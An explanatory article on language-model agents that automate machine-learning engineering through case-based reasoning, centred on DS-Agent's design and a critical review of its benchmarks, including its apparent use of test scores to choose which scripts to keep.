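# Language-model agents that automate machine-learning engineering with case-based reasoning, and what they show about automated AI research

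## Machine-learning engineering, language-model agents and case-based reasoning

Machine-learning engineering is the work of turning a dataset and a goal into a trained model that scores well on data it has not seen. An engineer cleans the data, chooses a type of model, trains it, measures its errors and tries again. Large language models can now do much of this work as agents that write code, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. Some of these agents also use case-based reasoning, a method that AI researchers developed in the 1980s. They keep a collection of earlier problems with their solutions, and start each new problem from the most similar ones. AI companies also depend on machine-learning engineering, so agents that do it well could speed up the development of the AI systems that follow them, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

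### From a dataset to a graded submission

Many tests of these agents use problems from Kaggle, a website that has run data-science competitions since 2010 and that Google bought in 2017. It had 13.3 million registered users by May 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025). Each competition supplies data, sets a scoring rule and ranks entrants on a leaderboard, with medals for those near the top.

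One competition, which ran from December 2017 to February 2018, dealt with transparent conducting oxides, which are used in solar cells and touch screens. Entrants had to predict each compound's formation energy, which indicates its stability, and its band gap, which indicates its transparency. Physicists can calculate both, but a trained model could screen candidates much faster. *NOMAD 2018 Kaggle Competition* (Sutton, Ghiringhelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 3,000 compounds. The organisers published the answers for 2,400 of them as training data and kept the answers for the other 600 secret.

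Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the known answers. A flexible model can fit them almost perfectly and still do badly on new compounds, a failure called overfitting. Competitors therefore set aside some of the training data, called validation data, and score the model on it. The winner used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring. His model represented each crystal by counts of short chains of neighbouring atoms and fed those counts into a standard regression method.

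A submission is just a list of predictions for the secret compounds. Kaggle scored these lists by root mean square logarithmic error, averaged over the two properties:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) × Σ [log((prediction + 1) / (true value + 1))]² )

A lower score is better. If the true band gap is 3 and the model predicts 3.4, the term inside the square brackets is log(4.4/4), or about 0.095.

During the competition, Kaggle showed entrants a public score calculated from 100 of the 600 secret compounds. The other 500, the private compounds, decided the final ranking. The winning entry had an error of 0.049 in cross-validation, 0.038 on the public compounds and 0.051 on the private ones. Its cross-validation error was therefore close to its private error, while its public error was much too low, perhaps only because 100 compounds make a small sample. A variant of the same model tied with the winning entry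 in cross-validation and had a higher public error (0.0394) but a slightly lower private one (0.0506), so choosing between the two by public score would have meant picking the worse model.

The last portion stays hidden because people choose their solutions by the scores they can see. In a Kaggle particle-physics challenge, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to the team adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, notes many complaints on Kaggle's forums about this problem, known as "overfitting to the holdout". Hidden data can also become a less reliable test if organisers keep reporting scores on it. By 2024 the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same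 100 secret tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this risk as a slow leak of information.

An agent computes a validation score on data it has set aside itself, and uses this score to choose between solutions. Its private-test score is the result on data whose answers it never sees. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions, compares agents with the private leaderboard. Its main measure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which an agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal.

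### Agents, scaffolds and earlier automation

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To train anything, it needs a scaffold (some papers say "harness"), which is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and search procedure. The scaffold sends the task to the model, runs the code the model writes, returns the output or error message, and repeats this until time runs out or the model signals that it is finished.

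The scaffold makes a large difference. Chan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds. Its medal rate was 8.7% in AIDE, which is built for Kaggle problems, compared with 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB, which are both general-purpose. AIDE kept prompting the model for a better solution for up to 24 hours, while runs in the other two tended to end early, sometimes within minutes.

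Software automated parts of this work well before language models could write code. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) reviews three such systems. Auto-WEKA searches for a learning algorithm and its settings together, using the results of past trials to decide what to try next. Auto-sklearn also starts its search from what worked on earlier datasets, and combines several of the resulting models at the end. TPOT evolves whole processing pipelines by a kind of artificial selection.

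All three search a set of options that their programmers fixed in advance. Such a search could have tuned the regression in the oxide competition, but it could not have produced the idea of counting chains of atoms, which took new code and some understanding of how crystals hold together. An agent can write that code, at least in principle, but the code may fail. GPT-4o in AIDE produced a valid submission in only about 55% of its attempts.

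### The case-based reasoning cycle

In *DS-Agent*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) blamed the low completion rates of earlier data-science agents mainly on unreasonable plans and on hallucination, where a language model makes things up. They addressed this by showing the model how people had solved similar problems.

The standard account of this method comes from Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*. Their first example is a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient with similar symptoms from two weeks before, and starts from that diagnosis and treatment. A case is a stored record of an earlier problem and its solution, and a case bank is the collection from which the system retrieves. The cycle has four steps:

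1. Retrieve: find the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse: carry the old solution over. Sometimes a plain copy will do. Otherwise the system adapts it, either by altering the old solution or by replaying the method that produced it under the new conditions.
3. Revise: test the proposed solution, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain: store whatever is likely to help later. This includes failures, so that the system can avoid repeating them.

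Case-based reasoning suits work that people learn more from experience than from theory, which includes much of machine-learning engineering. Lockheed put a case-based system into regular use in 1990 to decide which aircraft parts to load together into a curing oven. No theory covered the job, and only a few experienced people knew how to do it.

It also has an advantage at the third step. In medicine, as Aamodt and Plaza point out, months may pass before anyone knows whether a treatment worked. An agent can test a solution by running the code, though a long training run is still expensive. For a new competition on the hardness of alloys, for example, the agent might retrieve the oxide solution and base an experiment plan on it, specifying the data preparation, model, training and validation before writing any code. It would then run the plan, read the validation score, change the plan, and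 store the version that did best.

### How an agent finds a similar case

Agents based on language models usually judge similarity by comparing texts. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

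The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths.

Suppose each text gets only two numbers, and the new task has the vector (4, 3), whose length is 5. Case A has the vector (12, 5), of length 13, and case B has (0, 2), of length 2. The similarity to A is (4×12 + 3×5) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. The similarity to B is (4×0 + 3×2) / (5×2) = 0.60, so the agent retrieves A. Doubling A to (24, 10) leaves its similarity at 0.97, because only the direction of the vector matters. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. DS-Agent takes a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes a version that takes every case whose similarity is above a threshold.

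A high cosine similarity means that two descriptions resemble each other, but the old solution may still not work. The physician has to match patients on their symptoms rather than their hair colour, and an embedding may not match descriptions on the features that matter. To find out whether the retrieved cases help, researchers need an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes.

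### Retrieval-augmented generation and fine-tuning

Retrieval-augmented generation also places retrieved text in a model's prompt before it answers, and it is easy to confuse with case-based reasoning. Guo and colleagues set out the difference in formulas. In retrieval-augmented generation, the probability of a solution y to a task τ is

p(y | τ) = Σ p(c | τ) × p(y | c, τ)

where the sum runs over the cases c that the system might retrieve. The task alone determines which case comes up, and the model answers once. Case-based reasoning adds l, the feedback from the previous attempt. For a given l the formula becomes

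p(y | τ, l) = Σ p(c | τ, l) × p(y | c, τ, l)

After a bad validation score, the system can retrieve a different case as well as write a different solution. It also stores good solutions for later use, which retrieval-augmented generation does not require.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task. What the model learns is spread across its weights, where nobody can easily read it or remove a single item, whereas a case bank is a set of files that people can inspect and correct. Guo and colleagues avoided fine-tuning because the feedback for each example arrives only after code has finished running, and because updating billions of weights takes a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning can still work well. Stocker cites ML-Agent, whose developers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on nine machine-learning tasks. It outperformed an agent that used DeepSeek-R1,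 a model with 671 billion.

### When the case bank grows too large

Each retained case makes the bank a little slower to search. Eventually the search can cost more than the retrieved cases are worth, which case-based reasoning researchers call the swamping problem. The usual answer was to delete cases, and one established rule scored each stored item by

utility = (frequency of use × average saving) − cost of matching

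and removed any item whose utility was negative.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, objected that this rule came from systems that could solve every problem from first principles and used memory only to save time. A pure case-based system has no such fallback. If it deletes a rarely used case that is the only one for some kind of problem, it permanently loses the ability to solve that kind.

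Footprint deletion sorts cases by what the system would lose without them. No other case in the bank can solve a pivotal case. An auxiliary case covers only problems that some other single case also covers. Support cases come in groups with the same coverage, so the system can delete all but one case in each group without losing coverage. Spanning cases link areas that other cases already cover. The method removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when no others remain.

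Smyth and Keane tested this on a small system for valuing houses. It began with 50 cases, enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could hold at most 75 as it learned. With footprint deletion, it could still solve every problem at the end. Random deletion lowered its competence to 86%, and the utility rule lowered it further, to 80%. By their count, 27 of the original 50 cases would have been enough.

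The result assumes, as Smyth and Keane acknowledge, that the stored cases resemble future problems. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* later reported that their algorithm is also sensitive to noisy cases. *Remembering to Add* instead chooses which cases to add, rather than which to delete.

A language model can attempt a task with no case at all, so deleting a useful case would probably hurt its performance less than that of a pure case-based system. But a prompt has room for only a few cases, and a poor one may mislead the model. Developers differ on how much to store. Memento, an agent for general research tasks, keeps every experience, and its developers acknowledge the risk of swamping. Stocker's agent stores a solution only if the code ran without errors, produced a readable score and beat the best result so far. It also rejects near-duplicates of stored cases unless they score better.

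### What a case contains and where it comes from

A case can hold full code, a written insight into how to approach a kind of problem, or a short lesson from a single success or mistake. Cases can come from human solutions or from the agent's own earlier runs. Guo et al. and Stocker describe systems that combine these in different ways.

| System | Form of the case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Agent, insight bank | Written insight | Reports by Kaggle winners and summaries of top-ranked code; later also the agent's own successes |
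| DS-Agent, agent bank | Task description with full code | The agent's own runs |
| AutoMind | Written insight | 3,237 forum posts on 455 Kaggle competitions, and research papers |
| MARS | Short lesson | The agent's own attempts within one competition |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Short written strategy | The agent's own completed tasks, with a starting stock from 407 Kaggle competitions |
| Stocker's agent | Structured record with full code | The agent's own runs |

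Full code leaves the model with the least work, since it may need to make only small changes, and this helps weaker models most. But full code takes up a lot of the prompt and includes choices made for a different dataset. A written insight should apply to more problems, but the model has to turn it into working code. Lessons take up the least space in the prompt. MARS produces them by comparing a new solution with the best one so far and recording which change caused the difference in performance. A skill is a lesson of this kind that an agent can load when it judges the lesson relevant.

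Human solutions offer expertise that the agent may lack, but they also risk leakage, which means that the agent gets information about a task's answers that it would not have for a new task. An agent that retrieves the winner's report from the competition it is working on may score well without being any better at new problems. ML-Master 2.0 excludes the benchmark's own competitions from its starting stock of 407. An agent's own runs carry a different risk because the agent judges them by validation score. If a solution scores well through luck or overfitting, the agent stores it in the bank as a success and may copy it into later tasks.

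## How DS-Agent turns past solutions into a plan and a trained model

DS-Agent, which Guo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, is an agent that uses the case-based reasoning cycle. Stocker knows of no earlier data-science agent built on a language model that used the cycle explicitly. In its development stage, DS-Agent works on each task for several rounds, using ideas from Kaggle competitors, and stores the scripts that score well. In its deployment stage, it adapts one stored script to a new task in a single attempt.

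DS-Agent's design responded to the poor record of earlier agents. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) gave agents 15 tasks, most of which involved building or improving a machine-learning model. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, succeeded in almost 90% of runs when the task was to classify research papers in a well-known dataset by subject. It succeeded in 0 to 30% of runs on recent Kaggle challenges and on a task that involved training a language model on 10 million words. These rates are rough because the GPT-4 agent had only eight runs per task.

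Huang and colleagues named long-term planning and hallucination among the main problems. Their agent already wrote a research plan and a fact check before every action and kept a log of its work. The log made results worse on some simple tasks, perhaps by distracting the model. Guo and colleagues concluded that language models lacked precise knowledge of how to design a machine-learning model for a given task, and looked for that knowledge on Kaggle.

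### The bank of human insights

Guo and colleagues chose 12 recently completed competitions, four each for text, time series and tables. From each, they collected the reports that the top ten teams on the private leaderboard had shared and the ten code notebooks with the best public scores, for a total of at most 240 documents. They cleaned the reports but kept most of the wording. They had GPT-3.5 turn the notebooks into text by answering six questions about the code, covering the overall design, the model, its settings, the training objective, advanced techniques and other useful tricks.

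One of the reports comes from a competitor who finished third in a contest on scoring students' writing. The competitor used DeBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, and found training very unstable without a running average of the model's weights. The report ends by listing seven things that helped and seven that did not. A summary of finished code has no list of failures, because the code no longer includes failed attempts.

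The notebooks are also less reliable examples than the reports. Guo and colleagues picked the reports by private rank but the notebooks by public score, which competitors can raise by overfitting.

The bank covers only the three kinds of data in the chosen competitions. According to the instructions in Guo and colleagues' code repository, anyone who wants to use DS-Agent on other data, such as images, has to collect suitable cases by hand.

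### The development stage

Each task consists of a description in plain English, a scoring metric, a starter script that makes random guesses, and data for training, validation and testing. The test data is meant to stand in for Kaggle's private data. DS-Agent has five rounds to replace the random guesses with a trained model. Most steps use a language model with a different prompt for each job, and Guo and colleagues name each job.

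**Retrieve.** DS-Agent compares the task description with every case in the insight bank and takes the five with the highest cosine similarity. It does this only once per task, so all five rounds use the same cases, and a lower-ranked case never enters the prompt even if it would be more useful.

**ReviseRank.** The language model reads the task description, the log of the last run and the five cases, then ranks the cases by how much they should help with the next experiment. DS-Agent keeps only the top case. In the first round the log is empty, so the ranking depends on the description alone. Guo and colleagues could have trained the retriever on the results instead, but they judged both this and fine-tuning the language model too expensive.

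In the reuse step, the Planner receives the chosen case, the task description, the log and the latest script, and writes the experiment plan. Guo and colleagues' prompt limits the plan to a single experiment that tunes at most two settings and keeps the same data split. The Planner should introduce new techniques gradually, because the Programmer cannot handle too many instructions at once. Before settling on a plan, the Planner has to check whether the script already contains the proposed change.

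In the **Execute** step, the Programmer rewrites the whole script to carry out the plan, and DS-Agent runs it. If the run ends in an error, the Debugger explains the likely cause and then corrects the code, up to five times. The Logger then compares the plan, the output and the code changes, and writes a short summary that serves as the main feedback for the next round.

In the Retain step, DS-Agent stores the task description and the script if performance has improved, then returns to ReviseRank. The Programmer always starts the next round from the latest script, even if an earlier one did better.

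With GPT-4, every development run produced a trained model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, some runs failed despite these steps. Guo and colleagues traced five failures to unreasonable plans, two to plans too complicated to code, and eight to bugs that the Debugger could not fix.

### The deployment stage

The development stage leaves behind a second case bank, the agent bank, which contains pairs of a task description and a working script. For a new task τ, DS-Agent finds the pair (τ₀, s₀) whose description is most similar and gives it to a language model, the Adapter, which writes the new script s:

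p(s | τ) = p_LLM(s | (τ₀, s₀), τ)

Here p_LLM is the probability that the language model writes script s after reading the old pair and the new description. The formula contains no feedback because DS-Agent has no Planner, Debugger or second round at this stage. This makes a run more than 90% cheaper than in development, but it also means that a missing import or mismatched array sizes are enough to make the attempt fail.

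The pairs contain no scores. Stocker criticises this lack of quality records, which could affect retrieval. Two scripts from the same development task share one description, so they tie on similarity and the formula can't favour the better one.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which the old task is to forecast seven related quantities over the next 96 time steps, and the new task is to forecast 321 quantities. The stored script trains two neural networks of different types and combines their forecasts, giving more weight to the one with the lower validation error. The Adapter dropped one of the two networks, which is more than a minor edit. It also changed the number of quantities from 7 to 321 and doubled the width of the remaining network's hidden layers.

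The new script also kept some doubtful choices from the old one. Both versions divide the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, by ten at least once per pass over the data. After a few of the ten passes, the model can hardly learn any more. An adapted script can therefore run without errors and still carry over a setting that nobody has checked on the new data.

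### A worked illustration

The following example and its scores are invented. Suppose the task is to predict the star ratings, from 1 to 5, of 3,000 museum reviews. The metric is root mean squared error, so lower is better, and the starter script's random guesses score about 2.0.

In round 1, DS-Agent retrieves five cases about text. The log is empty, and the language model ranks a report on scoring student essays first because that task, like this one, turns a text into a number. The Planner proposes further training a small, general-purpose language model on the reviews. The Programmer's script crashes because it loads too many reviews into memory at once. The Debugger halves the number of reviews loaded at once, and the script then runs with a validation error of 0.92. The trained model's test predictions also beat random guessing, so DS-Agent stores the script.

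By round 2, the log shows that the validation error fell at first and then began to rise. The language model now gives a higher rank to a case whose author got steadier results by averaging a model's weights during training. The Planner specifies only that change. The validation error falls to 0.84, the test error falls too, and DS-Agent stores the new script. If both errors had risen, DS-Agent would not have stored the script, but round 3 would still have started from it.

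Later, a user brings theatre reviews with ratings from 1 to 10. The museum task's description is the most similar one in the agent bank. The Adapter reads it along with the stored script, changes the column names and the range of ratings, and returns a complete new script. DS-Agent runs the new script only once, so if the Adapter gets a column name wrong, the user gets an error message instead of a model.

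### The equations behind the loop

Case-based reasoning differs from retrieval-augmented generation in using the feedback l from the previous attempt. Guo and colleagues' full equation also includes the round number t, and sums over all the feedback that the previous round might have produced:

p(yᵗ | τ) = Σ_l p_E(lᵗ⁻¹ | τ) × Σ_c p_R(cᵗ | τ, lᵗ⁻¹) × p_LLM(yᵗ | cᵗ, τ, lᵗ⁻¹)

Here τ is the task, c a case and y a solution, which in DS-Agent is an experiment plan. The last evaluation produced feedback lᵗ⁻¹ with probability p_E, the retriever picks case c with probability p_R, and the language model writes solution y with probability p_LLM. In DS-Agent, the sum over c covers only the five retrieved cases, and ReviseRank takes the place of p_R. A further formula closes the loop:

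p_E(lᵗ | τ) = Σ_y p(yᵗ | τ) × p_E(lᵗ | yᵗ, τ)

The system writes a solution, the evaluation turns it into new feedback, and the feedback goes into the next round.

Guo and colleagues write that this loop leads to consistent improvement, but the equations do not imply it. Nothing in them makes a later solution more likely to be good than an earlier one. Suppose that a plan is either good or bad and that the log always reports correctly which it was. After a good plan, the next one is good with probability 0.6. After a bad plan, it is good with probability 0.5. If g is the chance that the current plan is good, the chance for the next one is

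0.6 × g + 0.5 × (1 − g)

Starting from g = 0.8, the chance falls to 0.58 in the next round and then settles at about 0.56, so this system gets worse even though it satisfies both equations. For the average plan to improve, the feedback has to repair bad plans more often than it spoils good ones, and only experiments can establish whether it does. The best score so far can never fall, even for a system that guesses at random and keeps its best guess.

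The equations also omit the previous script, which DS-Agent's Planner and Programmer both read, and represent the case bank as fixed, although the Retain step adds to it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, a paper that Guo co-wrote, later supplied a version with an explicit goal. Each case in Memento records a situation, the action taken and the reward that followed, and the bank M grows after every action. The system learns a value Q for each case, which estimates the total reward it can expect after choosing that case in situation s. The best rule for choosing a case is then

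μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, M, c)/α) / Σ_c′ exp(Q(s, M, c′)/α)

where the sum at the bottom covers every case c′ in the bank, and α sets how much variety to allow. If two cases have values of 1.0 and 0.5, the system picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 0.5, and 99% of the time when α is 0.1. DS-Agent has no such learned values and relies on the language model's judgement of which case will help.

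Memento's rule is limited by the accuracy of its Q estimates, and the language model that adapts the case does not itself improve. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a successor that also changes the contents of memory. It raises a skill's score after a success and rewrites the skill after a failure.

### A published run, round by round

Guo and colleagues print a complete five-round run by DS-Agent on chatgpt-prompt, a task of sorting short texts into categories. The scripts take the general-purpose language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and train them further on the task.

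| Round | Trained model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistic regression on word counts | 75.2% | 91.5% |
| 2 | BERT | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| 4 | RoBERTa, higher learning rate and longer training | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| 5 | DeBERTa, large version | 94.9% | 98.5% |

The run ended well, but validation accuracy fell 28 points in round 3. Round 4 repaired the round 3 script and scored higher than any earlier round, so starting from the latest script helped here. Guo and colleagues report validation accuracy for the first four rounds, but the "peak accuracy" of 98.46% they give for the last round is test accuracy. The comparable validation accuracy is 94.9%.

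The feedback in the loop was also less reliable than the equations might suggest. The log for round 4 repeats the log for round 1 word for word, so it reports logistic regression and 75.2% accuracy when the actual result was 90.6% with RoBERTa. This could be the Logger's mistake or a copying error in the paper. If the Planner received that log, it also had the correct script, and its next plan rightly referred to RoBERTa. That plan asked for a newer version of DeBERTa than the Programmer used. The final log recorded the version in the plan, so an agent that learns from such logs can draw lessons from experiments it never ran.

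The switch to DeBERTa fits the advice in the third-place report on student writing. But the printed run does not include the retrieved cases, so the idea may equally have come from the language model's own training.

### Test scores and the Retain step

In describing the two stages, Guo and colleagues say they use validation data to evaluate each trained model and test data to report its performance. Their account of the Retain step differs. They write that the trained model makes predictions on the test set at the end of each round, and DS-Agent stores the script if performance improves. The pseudocode in their appendix states the condition more explicitly as "the performance on test set is improved".

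The printed run is consistent with that rule. Every script submits its test predictions through a function in a separate file, and the output then shows the test accuracy. According to the repository's instructions, that file implements the task's metric, so the program must have had access to the test answers while the agent was working. The instructions do not cover the storage rule, so the main evidence for it is the paper's text and pseudocode. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, whose software DS-Agent builds on, agents receive the test data without the answers.

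The Logger also receives the full output, including the test score. In the printed run, it copied only the validation score into the log, so the Planner did not see the test score. The Logger's prompt does not forbid copying both. Two of the 12 development tasks, on handwriting and ethanol concentration, have no validation examples in Guo and colleagues' table of datasets. Unless the scripts for those tasks set aside some training data, the agent could have used only the test score to measure performance on unseen data.

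If DS-Agent used test scores to choose what to keep, the effect differs between the two stages. In development, any reported score that comes from the script with the best test result is too high, as a public leaderboard score can be for the same reason. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on 585 test examples, the number in the chatgpt-prompt task. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 585), or 1.24 percentage points, from chance alone. The best of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or about 1.4 points, above the true accuracy. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which would shrink the bias. The bias would be larger with a smaller test set, and one development task has only 79 test examples.

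Larger searches offer more room for this kind of error. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents' medal rate on MLE-bench rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the final submission was chosen by test score instead of validation score. These figures show that the choice of score can matter a great deal, but they do not give the size of DS-Agent's bias, because DS-Agent chooses among at most five scripts per run, on different tasks and by a different measure.

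Using test answers to choose scripts affects DS-Agent's deployment results less than its development results, because the 18 deployment tasks use different datasets from the 12 development tasks. A script chosen using one task's test answers does not contain the answers to another. The bank may still be better than one a user could build, because someone with a new problem usually has no test answers and would have to choose scripts by validation score.

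That choice would have changed which scripts the bank stored in the printed run. A rule based on test scores would have stored the scripts from rounds 1, 4 and 5, and one based on validation scores would also have stored the BERT script from round 2. The BERT script beat logistic regression by less than a point in validation but trailed it by 16 points on the test. Logistic regression's validation and test scores differ by an amount that would rarely arise by chance, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

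The paper does discuss a related danger, that an agent which keeps reusing its own solutions could amplify the language model's biases. One safeguard it gives is that DS-Agent stores only solutions that perform well, but this protects the bank only if the scores are sound. It also argues that the loop encourages new combinations of techniques, and that people will keep publishing better solutions that can be added to the bank. The paper is unclear about where DS-Agent saves its successful scripts, which affects how far the agent's own work could spread. In the main text, it saves them to both banks, so the Planner could later find them among the human insights, but in the pseudocode it saves them only to the agent bank.

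Researchers are now stricter about using test scores. Like the official MLE-bench leaderboard, *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) excludes submissions that used test-set feedback. Under that standard, an agent could not use DS-Agent's Retain rule, as written, on the competitions used to score it.

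## Developers' own tests of agents with and without a case bank

Guo and colleagues tested DS-Agent on 12 development-stage tasks and 18 deployment-stage tasks. Each set was split evenly among six types: regression and classification on text and on tables, and forecasting and classification on time series. The tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open-weight Mixtral, which are now far out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons are still useful, partly because one separates the effect of having a similar case from the effect of having any case at all.

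### Success and rank in the development stage

In the development stage, Guo and colleagues compared DS-Agent with ResearchAgent, which Huang and colleagues had built. They ran each agent five times per task with GPT-3.5 and five times with GPT-4. DS-Agent with GPT-4 succeeded in 100% of its runs. A run counted as a success if the agent built a model without an error within the allowed number of steps, even if the model predicted badly.

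To compare quality, the developers ranked the runs on each task by test score. The published ranks are consistent with a single list of all 20 runs on a task, with failed runs tied for the place after the last successful one. On the text task "feedback", for example, DS-Agent with GPT-4 seems to have taken places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, for a mean rank of 3.4 and a best rank of 1. DS-Agent with GPT-3.5 and ResearchAgent with GPT-4 each built one model, and these two models took places 5 and 6. The other 13 runs tied for place 8. An agent's mean rank therefore depends on both how often it built a model and how good its models were.

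Over all 12 tasks, DS-Agent with GPT-4 had a mean rank of 5.0 (lower is better), against 9.8 for ResearchAgent with the same model. Even with GPT-3.5, DS-Agent had a mean rank of 7.5. But the two agents differ in almost everything, including their prompts and how they debug code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cases.

In an ablation, Guo and colleagues removed parts of DS-Agent running on GPT-4 and compared the best of five runs. The full agent had an average best rank of 2.08, where lower is better. The average was 2.58 without ReviseRank, the step that reorders the retrieved cases after each round, and 3.41 without any cases.

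These differences are small for a test of only 12 tasks. If all three versions were equally good and their 15 runs on each task were ranked together, each version's best run would rank 16/6, or about 2.67, on average. Chance alone would give the 12-task average a standard deviation of about 0.5. The version without cases averaged about 1.5 standard deviations worse than 2.67, and the version without ReviseRank was close to 2.67. The result is weak evidence for using cases and little evidence for ReviseRank. Ranks also don't show the size of a difference, since a model can lose a place by a small or a large margin.

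### Why the best of several runs flatters an agent

Ranking agents by their best run favors those whose results vary more. Suppose agent A averages 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and agent B averages 78% with a standard deviation of 4. The best of five runs will be about 81% for A and almost 83% for B, although someone who will run an agent only once should prefer A.

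Guo and colleagues' own figures include an example. They compared DS-Agent with AutoGluon, a conventional program that builds models for tables automatically, on four development tasks. AutoGluon gives the same result every time, so they ran it once. These are the scores for DS-Agent with GPT-4:

| Task and measure | AutoGluon | DS-Agent, average of five | DS-Agent, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
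| Media campaign cost, error (lower is better) | 0.2707 | 0.2947 | 0.2858 |
| Wild blueberry yield, error (lower is better) | 305 | 267 | 182 |
| Spaceship Titanic, accuracy | 0.8044 | 0.7977 | 0.8062 |
| Enzyme substrate, AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.8683 | 0.8322 | 0.9761 |

DS-Agent wins three of the four tasks when judged by its best run, but only the blueberry task when judged by its average run. Guo and colleagues concluded that DS-Agent was far better on two tasks and about equal on the others, which is true only of the best runs. A user could also run the agent five times, but might not pick the best run without test scores.

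### One similar script works better than several

In the deployment stage, an agent has one attempt to write a working script. Guo and colleagues gave the language model either the most similar script from the agent bank, as DS-Agent does, a random script from the same bank, or no script. They ran each version ten times on each of the 18 tasks. The table gives mean ranks, so lower is better.

| Language model | No script | Random script | Most similar script |
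|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 17.1 |
| Mixtral | 45.3 | 39.4 | 35.5 |

Much of the gain came from the agents' code running more often. With the most similar script, GPT-4 built a model in 99% of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 85%, compared with 60% and 56% under the better of the two alternatives. Mixtral built one in 31% of attempts with the most similar script and 6% without a script.

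A random script barely helped GPT-4 and made GPT-3.5 worse, so an example has to be relevant to help much. The test is less informative about how similar the example has to be to the new task. The bank held six types of task, and if each task supplied a similar number of scripts, a random script would come from the right type only about one time in six. It was therefore often a mismatch, such as a forecasting script for a text classification task. Any script of the right type might have done nearly as well as the closest one.

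Giving the agent the most similar script can also worsen its results. With GPT-4, the script improved the mean rank on 16 of the 18 tasks and made no difference on one, predicting the age of crabs. On the remaining task, predicting the strength of concrete, the mean rank worsened from 15.3 without a script to 32.6 with one.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the script with a written insight from Kaggle, and the agent did worse on nearly all tasks. They concluded that a case consisting of a task and its code, the same form as the answer, is more useful than advice. This may be true only when the agent has a single attempt and no Debugger.

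The developers also tested GPT-3.5 with different numbers of scripts in the prompt. Results were worst with no script and best with one. Performance then fell quickly as they added more, which surprised them because extra examples usually help a language model. They suggest that the other scripts distract a model that has to adapt just one. GPT-3.5 handled long prompts poorly by today's standards, so a newer model might do better.

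### Later agents with larger stores

Later developers mostly ran their ablations on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench. An experienced engineer could solve each one in under two hours. Each competition accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the medal rate.

*AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a knowledge base compiled from code repositories and competition sites. The knowledge base covers which models suit which kind of data, how to prepare the data, and competitors' tricks. The agent finds entries by matching keywords such as "audio" in the task description, and it may ignore what it finds. It receives the advice on models only when it writes its first solutions.

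AutoMLGen also changes how the agent searches. A common method, Monte Carlo tree search, arranges attempted solutions in a tree and chooses which to extend, favoring those that have scored well and those the agent has explored little. The branches normally develop separately, but AutoMLGen links them so that a new solution can borrow from several old ones. Adding the knowledge base to plain tree search raised the medal count from 9 to 11 of 22, and then adding the links raised it to 15.

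The same group's next agent adds a memory that grows during a run. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, have the agent record the plan, outcome and analysis of each valid attempt. Before a new attempt, it drafts a plan and searches the memory for records that resemble the plan. After a crash, it searches for similar errors that it has already fixed. It ranks the records once by matching words and once by comparing embeddings, and combines the two ranks in a score:

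score = α / (k + rank by words) + (1 − α) / (k + rank by embedding)

Suppose α is 0.5 and k is 10. A record ranked first by words and fifth by embedding scores 0.5/11 + 0.5/15, or 0.079. A record ranked second on both lists scores 0.5/12 + 0.5/12, or 0.083, so it ranks higher overall. The formula favours records that rank fairly high on both lists, which guards against errors in either ranking.

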